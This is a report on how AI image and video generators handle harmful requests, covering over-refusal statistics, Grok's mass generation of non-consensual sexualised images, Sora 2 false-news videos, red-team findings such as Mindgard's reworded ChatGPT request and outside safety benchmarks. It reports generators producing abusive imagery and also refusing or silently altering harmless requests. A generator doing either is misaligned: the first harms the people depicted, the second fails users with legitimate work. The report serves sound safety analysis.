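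Jang accepted that OpenAI would need to revise its policies after seeing real use, and that critics might think it was lowering its standards. She made an exception for minors, for whom OpenAI chose stronger protection even if that meant less freedom. She quoted a colleague's comparison with ships, which are safest in the harbour but aren't built to stay there. One weakness of this comparison is that it leaves out the people most at risk from a fake photograph, who didn't choose to take that risk.

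### The argument for strict rules

The people harmed by a permissive rule often don't use the product. Someone whose classmate makes a fake nude of them gets none of the creative benefits Jang described, and a later change in policy won't remove the copies. Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice responded to AI videos by asking people to "please stop," according to Biometric Update.

A rule that depends on context needs a filter that can detect it. Jang said OpenAI's progress towards more precise controls had helped make looser rules possible. But in a discussion published by Lawfare, a researcher who had reviewed developers' methods for preventing nudification (making fake nudes from ordinary photographs) said no reliable method existed yet. If that's right, a company that allows harmless edits of real people will also let some abusive ones through, and a broader ban may be the only dependable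 protection.

People can't easily protect themselves by hiding their photographs either. The same researcher noted that some people are asked to make their social media accounts public for immigration or border checks.

Child-safety groups want companies to prevent abuse before a product reaches the public. The NSPCC has called for mandatory testing for this reason. Even Jang agreed that the balance is different for children.

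An opt-out requires the person depicted to act. BGR's *ChatGPT Celebrity Deepfakes Are Going Viral* said in March 2025 that it was unclear where or how people could opt out. In April, UTS (2025), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, noted that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could. OpenAI linked to an opt-out form in its guidance that July. An opt-out for public figures also does little to protect private people, whose faces the model may not know until someone uploads a photograph.

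Relying on an opt-out went badly for Meta in 2026. Its Muse Image model let people make pictures from public Instagram accounts, which Meta included by default. Meta didn't notify users, who had to go through several settings to opt out, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*. Meta withdrew the feature after a public outcry.

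Heritage, a conservative think tank, concluded that without meaningful guardrails, companies will keep pushing the limits. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Meta's AI Image Tool Pullback Shows the Market* argues instead that public pressure worked and government should stay out. Cato has a point about Meta, which reversed course quickly. But one person depicted in an abusive image has much less influence over a company than the millions of Instagram users who had a reason to complain about Meta's feature.

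Strict rules also block too much, including some satire, swimwear advertisements and harmless edits of family photographs. BGR responded to the concern about satire by arguing that cartoonists never needed ChatGPT and that nobody mistakes their work for a photograph. This is a good argument for restricting realistic pictures more than cartoons, as OpenAI's current policy does. But that approach still blocks some satire, because satirists have long used photomontage, and some jokes work only if the picture briefly looks real.

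### How often do harmless requests get blocked?

In OpenAI's September 2025 test of Sora 2, the filters blocked about one in 19 benign videos about self-harm, but only one in 112 benign videos about extremism and hate. A charity making a film about recovery from self-harm might often have harmless clips blocked.

OpenAI published more detailed results for GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025. It measured the filters alone, then added refusals by the chat model:

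| Test | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with chat refusals | Acceptable requests refused, filters only | Acceptable requests refused, with chat refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers' conversations | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic conversations | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Realistic scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' conversations, the extra layer removed about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled the mistaken refusals. The tradeoff was worse on the synthetic conversations, where unsafe results fell by 0.6 percentage points while mistaken refusals rose by 6.9. This might be worthwhile for a severe harm, but it's hard to justify for blocking mildly violent cartoons.

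Mistaken refusals were about 20 times rarer in the realistic scenarios than in the red-teamers' conversations, so tests full of borderline requests greatly exaggerate how often an ordinary user gets blocked. But unsafe results were more common in the realistic scenarios, perhaps because requests in everyday language contained fewer signs for the safeguards to detect. OpenAI has since rebuilt the refusal layer, so the balance between mistaken refusals and unsafe results may be different in its current products.

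An average of 0.7% can also hide a big problem for a small group. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a lingerie and sleepwear seller reported that Google's image model had suddenly started rejecting product pictures and even text requests for nightgowns. Another developer's virtual try-on tool worked for office wear and hiking clothes but often failed for sleepwear and beachwear, even with instructions to avoid any hint of sexualisation. A third person suspected that Google had become more cautious because of Grok.

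A forum thread can't show how common these failures are, because people rarely post about a filter that works. Another user complained about the opposite problem in *Urgent Concern Regarding NSFW Image Generation and User Safety in Gemini*, warning that Gemini would turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a revealing picture. That user had an older model, so Google may have tightened its filters between the two complaints. But a filter that checks only the finished picture would struggle to satisfy both users, because it can't detect whether the person pictured consented.

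Developers can also lose time because they don't know what the rules allow. In *Content policy clarification*, Julie asked Google whether she could sell illustrations based on children's photographs if their parents consented. She wanted written confirmation before building the service. She was told that Google doesn't issue such approvals, so she would have to risk building something that the filters later blocked.

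Researchers have started to measure over-refusal independently of the companies. *OVERT* (2025) is a benchmark with 4,600 benign prompts and 1,785 unsafe ones in nine categories. The benign prompts were written automatically to resemble requests that generators tend to refuse, so the benchmark is better for comparing generators than for estimating how often ordinary users get blocked.

Such comparisons also depend on whose rules define "benign". If a benchmark treated artistic nudes as harmless, a company that bans all nudity would be marked wrong each time it followed its own rule and blocked one.

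### Alternatives to a flat refusal

A system can rewrite a request before it reaches the generator, as the first Sora did when users asked for the style of a living artist. The user gets a result, but it may not be what they asked for. Suppose a history teacher asks for a First World War trench after a gas attack, and the system quietly changes this to tired soldiers in clean uniforms. The picture breaks no rule, but it misleads the class, and the teacher may not realise the system changed the request.

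In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range made no sense, so Gemini drew racially diverse soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Gemini also refused some harmless requests. Google restored pictures of people later that year.

The thinking mode of Images 2.0 can produce a safe version of a picture without first rewriting the prompt. But OpenAI's test of that mode counted any harmless image as a safe output, whether or not it was useful, so a landscape would pass as a response to a legitimate request for a surgical illustration. Testers could fix this by also scoring how well each picture matches the acceptable parts of the request. The product could also tell users what it changed, though this would help people trying to find the limits.

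Narrower rules for minors let a company protect children without putting the same restrictions on every adult. For Sora 2, OpenAI applied stricter thresholds to users it believed were under 18 and separately tightened the limits on videos made from uploads that appeared to show a minor. Both measures depend on estimating age, so a teenager who passes for an adult gets the looser rules. Julie's illustrations also show that a parent's consent may make no difference if the filter only detects a child.

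The last option is to require consent for a likeness. Sora's "characters" feature, originally called cameo, let users decide who could put them in videos. According to OpenAI, users could withdraw permission at any time, and they could see and delete every video that included them, even other people's drafts. This gave them much more control than an opt-out list, but withdrawing permission couldn't delete copies already saved elsewhere. A consent rule also prevents most realistic satire of public figures, since few politicians will agree to be mocked.

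Consent is harder to check when the person doesn't have an account, and for uploaded photographs Sora relied on the user's word that the person had consented. Black Forest Labs requires "verified, documented" consent for sexual or degrading pictures of real people, and extends its policy to modified versions of its models. Its wording is the strictest of the four policies, but someone who runs a FLUX model on their own computer can generate the picture without showing anyone proof of consent.

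A company can also let people complain afterwards. Google has a form for anyone whose likeness another user has generated or altered in the Gemini app without consent. The person must be at least 18, so minors can't use the form. They must also have a personal Google account, live in a supported region and take a selfie to prove they are the person in the picture. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the account of the user who made the picture, but the victim has to request removal separately.

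## What got through after release?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, three products generated harmful pictures and videos, at least some of which their makers' rules prohibited. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted millions of sexualised pictures in under two weeks. OpenAI's Sora 2 made realistic videos of false news, and ChatGPT drew graphic violence that nobody had asked for.

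These cases don't show how often generators fail. Journalists and watchdogs test products they already suspect, and a test that finds nothing rarely makes the news. Grok also posted its pictures publicly, where researchers could collect them, while a ChatGPT user's pictures stay private unless the user shares them. A generator with worse filters but private output might attract much less attention.

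Cases found after release can help explain why harmful output gets through. The developer may never have tested for the problem, or may have known about it and released the product anyway. The rules may have allowed the output, or a filter that was supposed to block it may have missed it. Outsiders often can't tell which of these happened, and sometimes more than one did.

### Grok's pictures of real people

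xAI, which made Grok and has since changed its name, doesn't appear to have published any pre-release test of how Grok edits photographs of real people. X had a legal duty to look for such risks, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the dangers of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had left Grok out of all three of its annual risk reports. One of those reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on X as a low risk because X judged its controls to be adequate. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

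In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of women and children to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

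### How many of the pictures were sexualised?

Researchers and journalists made four counts, each with its own definition. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud counted images of people in "minimal attire". The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images over 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Conger and her colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, drew a random sample and included men and children. The CCDH figures cited here come from The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

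| Who counted | Images examined | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Oh | One day's posts | Early January | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| CCDH | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | 65% were sexualised, or 3 million over 11 days |

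The estimates are closer when expressed as hourly rates, at 6,700 images for Oh, about 8,300 for the Times and about 11,400 for CCDH. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what each group counted.

The Times estimate is deliberately cautious, and it may also be too low because the model that judged whether pictures were sexual may have missed some. That model was probably OpenAI's free moderation model, since the article links to OpenAI's moderation guide. When Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested OpenAI's model on sexual prompts, it flagged far fewer pictures from one generator than human raters would have.

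CCDH graded the images with GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model had an F1 score of 95%, and people checked the images of children by hand, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). With 20,000 random images, sampling error is less than one percentage point either way, so the definition of "sexualised" affects the estimate far more. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include a picture like Musk's own. It didn't examine the original photographs or the prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, so nobody knows how many of the 3 million pictures were non-consensual.

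The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. CCDH scaled these up to 23,338, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Vergnolle writes that Grok generated "at least 23,000" CSAM images, which makes the estimate sound like a minimum. The claim also treats every sexualised image as CSAM, although CCDH's definition was broader than the law's. Bouchaud's team found that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but that figure covers all images, sexualised or not. The team relied on Google's Gemini to judge ages, according to AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

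These percentages exclude requests that Grok refused, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's unsafe output rates. Even if Grok had refused nine requests in ten, 65% of the pictures it posted could still have been sexualised.

### X's restrictions and the retests

On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of pictures. X later said it would stop all users from asking Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, a restriction that Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* dates to 14 January.

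Conger and colleagues found that by 22 January, under the new restriction, Grok's X account was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis but still drew them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also reported that the restriction didn't cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private.

Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). In the first round, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%), according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). Five days later it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), even though the reporters said the people in the pictures hadn't consented. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten, so the second round is weak evidence of improvement.

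Grok's public account produced fewer sexualized images than before, but the chatbot still produced them even when reporters warned that the subjects were vulnerable or would feel humiliated, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. The Ukrainian site dev.ua reported that Reuters also tried similar requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. So the safeguards that other companies already had could catch such requests.

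Two later investigations examined material that users had already made public. In April, NBC News found dozens of new sexualised images of real people on X from the previous month, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Under Fire*. NBC wasn't trying to count them all, so its figure isn't comparable with the 200,000 or so a day in early January. In June, WIRED looked through hundreds of public Grok.com links and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos made without consent, some of them photorealistic, IBTimes UK reported. The links disappeared after WIRED asked about them. Users' other creations were private by default, so the total could have been much larger. Guides to getting round the restrictions were also circulating openly, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

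Overall, the retests suggest that X reduced the public flood but that xAI didn't reliably stop Grok from making the pictures.

### What regulators have found

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January. One question was whether X had updated its risk assessment before significantly changing its service, as British law requires (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). By mid-October, Ofcom had gathered extensive evidence, including on how X assessed the risk of illegal content, but hadn't reached even a provisional view on whether X broke the law.

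Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because the law doesn't fully cover chatbots. Ofcom reports that xAI nevertheless agreed early in the year to block pictures of real people in revealing clothes on that service. This is hard to reconcile with the New York Times and Reuters findings, but the block may have come after their tests, covered only some countries or worked badly. xAI later also stopped people with British internet addresses from using the service to make or view pornographic images.

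Other authorities have gone further than Ofcom. News' *Grok is in trouble again due to Deepfake content* (2026) reports that a Dutch court ruled that Grok must stop generating images that undress adults or children, and that eight bodies were still investigating in April. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner published preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building in proper safeguards from the start. The commissioner hadn't yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). SpaceX, which had bought xAI, told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal complaints, some of them about Grok.

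The European Commission hadn't announced a decision by 3 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives 2 December as the start date of an EU ban on AI systems that make such images. The Commission may have the evidence to establish what xAI tested, because in January it ordered X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

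### Why Grok's safeguards failed

xAI called the problem "isolated" and blamed "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). "Isolated" is a strange word for something that showed up in about half of the pictures or more.

xAI's policy was part of the cause. At the time, it didn't clearly cover bikini pictures of real people, so a filter could have followed the policy and still allowed many of the pictures. The policy did clearly forbid sexualising children, so images that did this either got past a filter or weren't checked by one that could recognise them.

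xAI may also have skipped an obvious test. The requests were simple, and a tester who tried them on a few dozen photographs would almost certainly have discovered the problem. But xAI could have run that test, seen the results and released the feature anyway. Vergnolle thinks the company removed the guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The public evidence doesn't show whether xAI failed to test or accepted a gap it knew about. A missing test also can't explain why the flood continued until 8 January, because by then the pictures had been appearing in public for more than a week.

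### Sora 2's first weeks

OpenAI disclosed far more about its testing of Sora 2. Before the release on 30 September 2025, outside testers tried to make videos involving sexual content, extremism, self-harm, violence, political persuasion and misuse of people's likenesses, among other subjects. The filters blocked at least 95% of unsafe videos in every category OpenAI reported. People downloaded the app a million times in its first five days. Within weeks there were problems with copyright, dead people and false news, none of which OpenAI had listed among the subjects its testers covered.

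OpenAI's rules allowed the videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and other dead celebrities, because its ban on depicting public figures exempted historical figures. It later added an opt-out, which protects only the people whose estates use it. OpenAI hasn't published a count of these videos or a test of how well the opt-out works, so it's hard to judge the scale of the problem or how much the opt-out has helped.

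Something similar happened with copyrighted characters. Users made videos of famous cartoon and game characters, which OpenAI initially allowed unless the owner objected. On 3 October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders more control, closer to an opt-in system. More red-teaming of the filters would have done little to prevent either problem, because testers look for output that breaks the rules. But testers could have warned OpenAI that the rules themselves would upset people.

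### The false news videos

Rubinson and Chomnalez tested how readily Sora 2 made videos of false news. On 14 October, they asked it for a video of each of the 20 most recent false claims in NewsGuard's database that didn't centre on a named public official. All 20 claims had spread online since 24 September. Sora made videos for 16 of them, some only after the researchers reworded the request.

Most of the videos looked like news broadcasts, with an anchor reading the false claim. Others showed the supposed event, such as a Moldovan election official destroying ballots or immigration officers detaining a toddler. Five of the claims came from Russian influence operations, and Sora made videos of all five. It also produced a fake Coca-Cola spokesperson, although OpenAI prohibits misleading people through impersonation.

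The widely quoted 80% rests on so few claims that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The analysts also left out six claims about public officials because Sora's rules blocked such people. If they had included those six and Sora had refused them all, the figure would have been 62%. Leaving them out was reasonable for a study of what the rules didn't already cover, but it makes 80% a poor estimate for false news in general.

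Fake news reports about an airline or a drink aren't necessarily political persuasion, so OpenAI's filters could have let these videos through and still earned the 95.5% score that OpenAI reported for blocking forbidden political persuasion.

NewsGuard identified three Sora videos that users had shared as evidence that police pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The videos got millions of views on X, Instagram and TikTok, and many viewers seemed to believe them even though the Sora watermark was still visible.

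OpenAI acknowledged before launch that classifiers would struggle to detect some deceptive content, and planned to rely partly on watermarks and metadata. It therefore seems to have accepted this gap when it launched. The watermark was weak protection, because a free online tool removed it in about four minutes. OpenAI's spokesperson described the company's other tracing tools but didn't answer NewsGuard's question about how easily people could remove the watermark.

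In a follow-up, NewsGuard removed the watermarks from 20 Sora videos of false claims and asked three chatbots about them. The Decoder reported that Grok failed to identify the videos as AI-generated 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. With the watermarks intact, the failure rates were 30% for Grok, 7.5% for ChatGPT and zero for Gemini. The chatbots apparently relied heavily on the visible watermark, so people who ask them whether a video is real might be relying on it too.

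The follow-up didn't measure Sora's refusal rate, so it can't show whether OpenAI's filters had improved since October. OpenAI added safeguards while Sora was available, but it closed the product in April 2026, so nobody can repeat the original test on the public app.

Other failures in those weeks look more like mistakes by the filters. RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025) reports that researchers told the Guardian they could make videos of mass shootings and bomb scares despite OpenAI's ban on promoting violence. OpenAI permitted some fictional violence, so it's hard to be sure the filters were wrong without knowing what the videos showed. A civil rights group blamed racist, homophobic and misogynistic videos on the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate", which would mean the fault was in OpenAI's rules rather than its filters.

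### ChatGPT's violent pictures

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that about 99% of adversarial prompts to ChatGPT Images 2.0 ended without a forbidden picture.

The following month Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told OpenAI that a small change to a popular and harmless request could make ChatGPT draw graphic violence and sexualised images, though the request didn't ask for either. Mindgard showed the BBC pictures of adults with severe injuries, some of them nude or in sexualised poses, and some that seemed to depict non-consensual violence. None of the people were real. The researcher who found the problem said the pictures left him in tears.

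OpenAI replied publicly after the BBC contacted it. "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt," the company said, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026), which covered the BBC's findings on 19 June. Mindgard published its own account on 22 June. By then, OpenAI apparently still hadn't answered Mindgard's May report, according to Malwarebytes.

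The repair was incomplete, at least at first. Mindgard said that further small changes to the request still produced disturbing pictures. In February, Mindgard had described an earlier weakness that let ChatGPT make nude images with public figures' faces. OpenAI said it had fixed that problem, but Mindgard still got worrying results after slightly altering its request. Mindgard sells security testing and has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but the BBC also saw ChatGPT produce the violent pictures.

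Neither Mindgard's findings nor the BBC's included a count of attempts and successes. One violent picture in 100 attempts would be consistent with OpenAI's published results, but if the altered request worked nearly every time, it would reveal a weakness that an average over thousands of different prompts can hide. The difference would also matter greatly for ordinary users, because the original request was popular and many people were probably trying their own variations.

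This was a filter failure, since OpenAI's rules forbid sexual violence and the pictures passed every check. The output filter's failure is more worrying than the first check's. An innocent-looking request might understandably get past the first check, but the output filter received the finished picture, and severe injuries and nudity are much easier to see than a lack of consent or a false claim. Neither OpenAI nor Mindgard has publicly explained why the output filter didn't block the pictures.

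OpenAI may also have failed to test whether innocent requests produce violent images. Its published image evaluations concentrate on prompts written to cause trouble, but this weakness began with a joke that ordinary users were sharing. Google had already described the value of such tests in its work on Veo 3. OpenAI may have run them without publishing the results, and even a good test of popular requests might not have included Mindgard's small change.

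OpenAI released its next image generator, Images 2.5, in September. It found no statistically significant difference from Images 2.0 on violence and gore. OpenAI didn't say whether its test prompts included any like Mindgard's, so the results don't establish whether the June repair lasted.

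## Do outside tests agree with the developers?

OpenAI reports that about 99% of adversarial prompts to its image generators end without a forbidden picture. Outside researchers usually report much lower scores. Some of the gap comes from differences between tests, since the same generator can score 97% on one outside test and 17% on another. Both OpenAI and outside researchers find that safeguards handle nudity better than subtler harms such as fraud.

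### One generator, five scores

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined seven leading AI models, including two image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. The researchers sent requests to the generators through APIs.

They took 315 openly harmful prompts from T2ISafety, a public benchmark with eight categories, including violence, hate, public figures and intellectual property. A model built for the benchmark judged the images. They also tried requests for nudity, gore and hate, disguised using two published methods, one older and one newer. Each method supplied 100 prompts per category, and Grok 4 Fast judged the results. Finally, they wrote a private set of prompts based on China's rules for generative AI. Qwen3-VL judged those images, and people reviewed the borderline ones.

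The table adds results from FVH-Bench, the October 2026 benchmark of forged records, dangerous diagrams and other images that help someone do harm. The table shows the share of prompts that produced no harmful image, because the generator either refused or drew something acceptable. All figures outside the T2ISafety row are calculated from the published rates.

| Test | Prompts | Nano Banana Pro | Seedream 4.5 |
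|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests, older method | 300 | 97% | 86% |
| Disguised requests, newer method | 300 | 72% | 62% |
| Chinese regulations | Private set | 72% | 68% |
| T2ISafety | 315 | 52% | 40% |
| FVH-Bench | 669 | 17% or less | 43% or less |

Nano Banana Pro's score fell from 97% to 72% when the method of disguising the prompts changed but the generator, the judge and the three categories stayed the same. Readers can therefore conclude little from a developer's 99% unless they know how hard the prompts were.

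The ranking also depends on the test. Nano Banana Pro did better than Seedream on every test except FVH-Bench. The exception is probably due to its greater skill at the legible text and tidy layouts that make a forged document useful. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable generators tended to produce more harmful images of this kind, so a generator can look safe on such a test because it makes poor images. Google's original Nano Banana refused about as many requests as the Pro version, but only 25% of its images scored above 4 out of 5 for fulfilling the harmful purpose, compared with 86% for Pro. Alibaba's Wan 2.7 Image refused almost nothing, yet only 17% of its images scored that high.

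The headline safe rates in Ma and colleagues' report count safe images but leave out refusals. For disguised requests, the rates are 54% for Nano Banana Pro and 19.67% for Seedream. With the newer method, Seedream refused 58% of the nudity requests, drew a harmful image for 12% and a safe one for 30%. Nano Banana Pro refused 2%, drew a harmful image for 25% and a safe one for 73%. Counting only safe images puts Nano Banana Pro far ahead, even though it produced harmful images about twice as often. The published safe rates on the Chinese rules, 65.59% and 57.53%, also leave out refusals.

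The T2ISafety figures are the least certain. The written definition counts refusals as safe, but the chart shows refusals, unsafe images and safe images as separate parts of each bar. Both generators refused about 21% of the prompts, so if the 52% and 40% exclude refusals, the comparable scores would be about 73% and 61%. The report's leaderboard lists 60% and 47.94% for the same test, and the report doesn't explain the difference.

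The weak categories also differed between tests. Intellectual property was among the safest subjects on T2ISafety, with up to 75% of results safe, but one of the weakest under the Chinese rules. This may be because the private prompts hinted at violations, while the public ones asked for them openly.

### Softening a request or blocking it

Ma and colleagues think the two generators handle harmful requests differently. Nano Banana Pro tends to turn a request into a safer image, which they call "implicit sanitization". When asked for violence, it might draw a dangerous scene without gore. This often works, but the softened picture can still demean someone or show a crime.

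Ma and colleagues call Seedream's approach "block-or-leak". Seedream refuses many requests outright, but when a request gets past the block, the image tends to be worse. Some of its failures were chaotic, exaggerated scenes, and others contained distorted or abstract human anatomy. If a block fails, the user gets whatever the model would have drawn without it, whereas a model that softens requests can still reduce the harm when a filter misses one.

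This description fits the results for nudity and gore, where Seedream refused over half of the newer disguised requests and Nano Banana Pro refused 10% or fewer. For hate, however, Nano Banana Pro refused 43% of the requests and Seedream only 11%, and 84% of Seedream's results were harmful. Hate also accounts for most of the difference in how severe the judge found the two generators' images. So "block-or-leak" may describe how Seedream handles certain subjects better than Seedream as a whole.

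### An outside test of OpenAI's generator

Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT Image 2, apparently the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0. It refused 5.38% of the requests on FVH-Bench, more than any of the other ten generators; the average was 2.45%. But about 95% of the images it made scored above 4 for fulfilling the harmful purpose, so roughly nine in ten prompts produced an image that would clearly help someone do harm.

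In OpenAI's own test, by contrast, Images 2.0 showed a violating image for 2.45% of prompts about wrongdoing. Wrongdoing is the closest match among OpenAI's categories because it covers requests for help with crimes.

The gap is partly due to different rules. OpenAI may allow some images that Zhu and colleagues count as harmful, because it also has to serve users such as film-makers who need a fake bank statement. But five people reviewed each prompt for FVH-Bench, and at least four had to agree that it had a clear harmful objective. OpenAI forbids scams and impersonation, so many of the requests probably broke its rules too.

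OpenAI's prompts may also have asked for fewer forged documents, or its grader may have missed them. A grader that checks for weapons and injuries could pass a fake record as harmless. Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores of three AI models from different companies, and the averages agreed closely with human ratings on 300 images. They plan to publish their prompts and code if the paper is accepted. OpenAI could then run the same prompts through ChatGPT and report how its own grader rated the results.

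### Which differences can be checked?

| Difference | Why it matters | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | China's rules on "political subversion" may cover satire that OpenAI allows | Judge the same images under both sets of rules |
| Prompts | Harder prompts can lower a score by 25 points | Run the same prompts on both products |
| Grader | Automated judges disagree about which images are harmful | Have several judges and some people grade the same images |
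| Access | An API or downloaded model may lack some of the app's checks | Send the same prompts by each route |
| Counting | Leaving out refusals can reverse a ranking | Recalculate from the raw counts |
| Date | Companies change filters without renaming the product | Save the images, since testers often can't rerun an old version |

Readers can correct for differences in counting method if the researchers publish enough detail, as Ma and colleagues did for the disguised requests. Correcting for differences in prompts, graders or access requires new tests. The test date is the hardest to correct for, because the filters on Nano Banana Pro may have changed since January.

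The choice of grader can greatly change a test's result. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four automated judges on the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard marked 1.21% of them as unsafe, while Llama Guard 3 marked 12.76%. These were ordinary training images rather than responses to adversarial prompts, so the difference could be smaller on a safety test. But if two graders differed that much on one generator's output, a 99% safety score from one could be close to 90% from the other.

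How researchers access a generator determines which safeguards they test. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* measured what seven downloadable generators would draw with every external filter switched off. *InGuard* (2026) tested five downloadable generators, including Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2-klein. Between 72% and 91% of the prompts for gore produced gory images, and between 31% and 77% of those for pornography produced pornographic ones. These results apply to the models, not to a commercial service that runs one of them behind filters.

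*InGuard* also roughly estimates how often harmful content appears when the prompt didn't ask for it. Gore appeared in response to 0.4% to 3.2% of prompts that didn't request it, and pornography in response to 0.1% to 0.5%. The judge may have misclassified some of these outputs. OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 has no such figure for ordinary requests.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can't repeat a developer's test without the prompts, but they can judge how much to trust the result if the developer describes the test well. OpenAI and Google differ a lot in how much they publish.

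| Document | Results by category | Sample size | Failure rates | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sora, 2024 | Yes | About 200 violating samples per category | How much the filters caught | Yes, in nine countries |
| OpenAI, Sora 2, 2025 | Yes | "Thousands" of prompts | Share of unsafe videos blocked | Yes |
| OpenAI, Images 2.5, 2026 | Nine categories | Not given | Unsafe output rates | Not mentioned |
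| Google, Gemini Omni Flash, 2026 | No | Not given | Not given | Specialists from outside the development team, who may work for Google |

Google DeepMind lists the kinds of testing it did in the Omni Flash model card but gives no safety scores, so a reader can't tell whether the model did well. The company promised to publish results on the model's abilities once developers got access, but didn't promise safety results.

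OpenAI publishes more, but its reporting hasn't consistently improved. In April, it gave the number of prompts in its test of Images 2.0. In its September card for Images 2.5, it gives percentages for each category but not the number of prompts, although it warns that the varying sample sizes affect how precise the results are. A careful reader can work out likely counts from the decimals, but OpenAI should publish them.

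For some generators, such as xAI's, outside tests may be the main evidence available. On FVH-Bench, Grok Imagine Image 2.0 refused 1.05% of requests, and 79% of its images scored above 4. The benchmark doesn't cover edits to photographs of real people, which caused the scandal in January.

### Is red-teaming for show?

Feffer and colleagues argued in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) that red-teaming can amount to a show of safety if nobody states what it covers or how the results must be reported. A company could hire a few testers for an afternoon, fix what they found and announce that experts had red-teamed the product. Another could spend six months on the work and make the same announcement, and customers would have no way to tell the difference.

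One reply is that red-teaming is meant to find failures nobody has thought of, not to produce a score. It has found such failures. One of them led to OpenAI's biological policy for images, and no fixed set of prompts would have shown that the policy was missing. This makes red-teaming useful for improving a product, but the fact that a developer did it still isn't good evidence that the finished product is safe.

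Developers can also object that full disclosure would help attackers. This is a strong argument against publishing successful prompts. It is a weak one against publishing the number of testers, the hours they spent, the subjects they covered, how many attempts succeeded and how many of those still worked after the fixes, because attackers couldn't learn what to type from these details. OpenAI published some of them for the first Sora.

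Outside benchmarks have the same problem with secrecy. T2ISafety's prompts are public, so anyone can repeat the test, but developers can also prepare for it. Ma and colleagues' set, based on the Chinese rules, is private, which prevents such preparation but also keeps readers from checking the set until the researchers release it.

### What the EU now bans

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The ban comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act. The European Commission's original proposal didn't include it. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, added it in March 2026, and the European Parliament backed a similar ban on intimate content, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus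 on AI has been published*.

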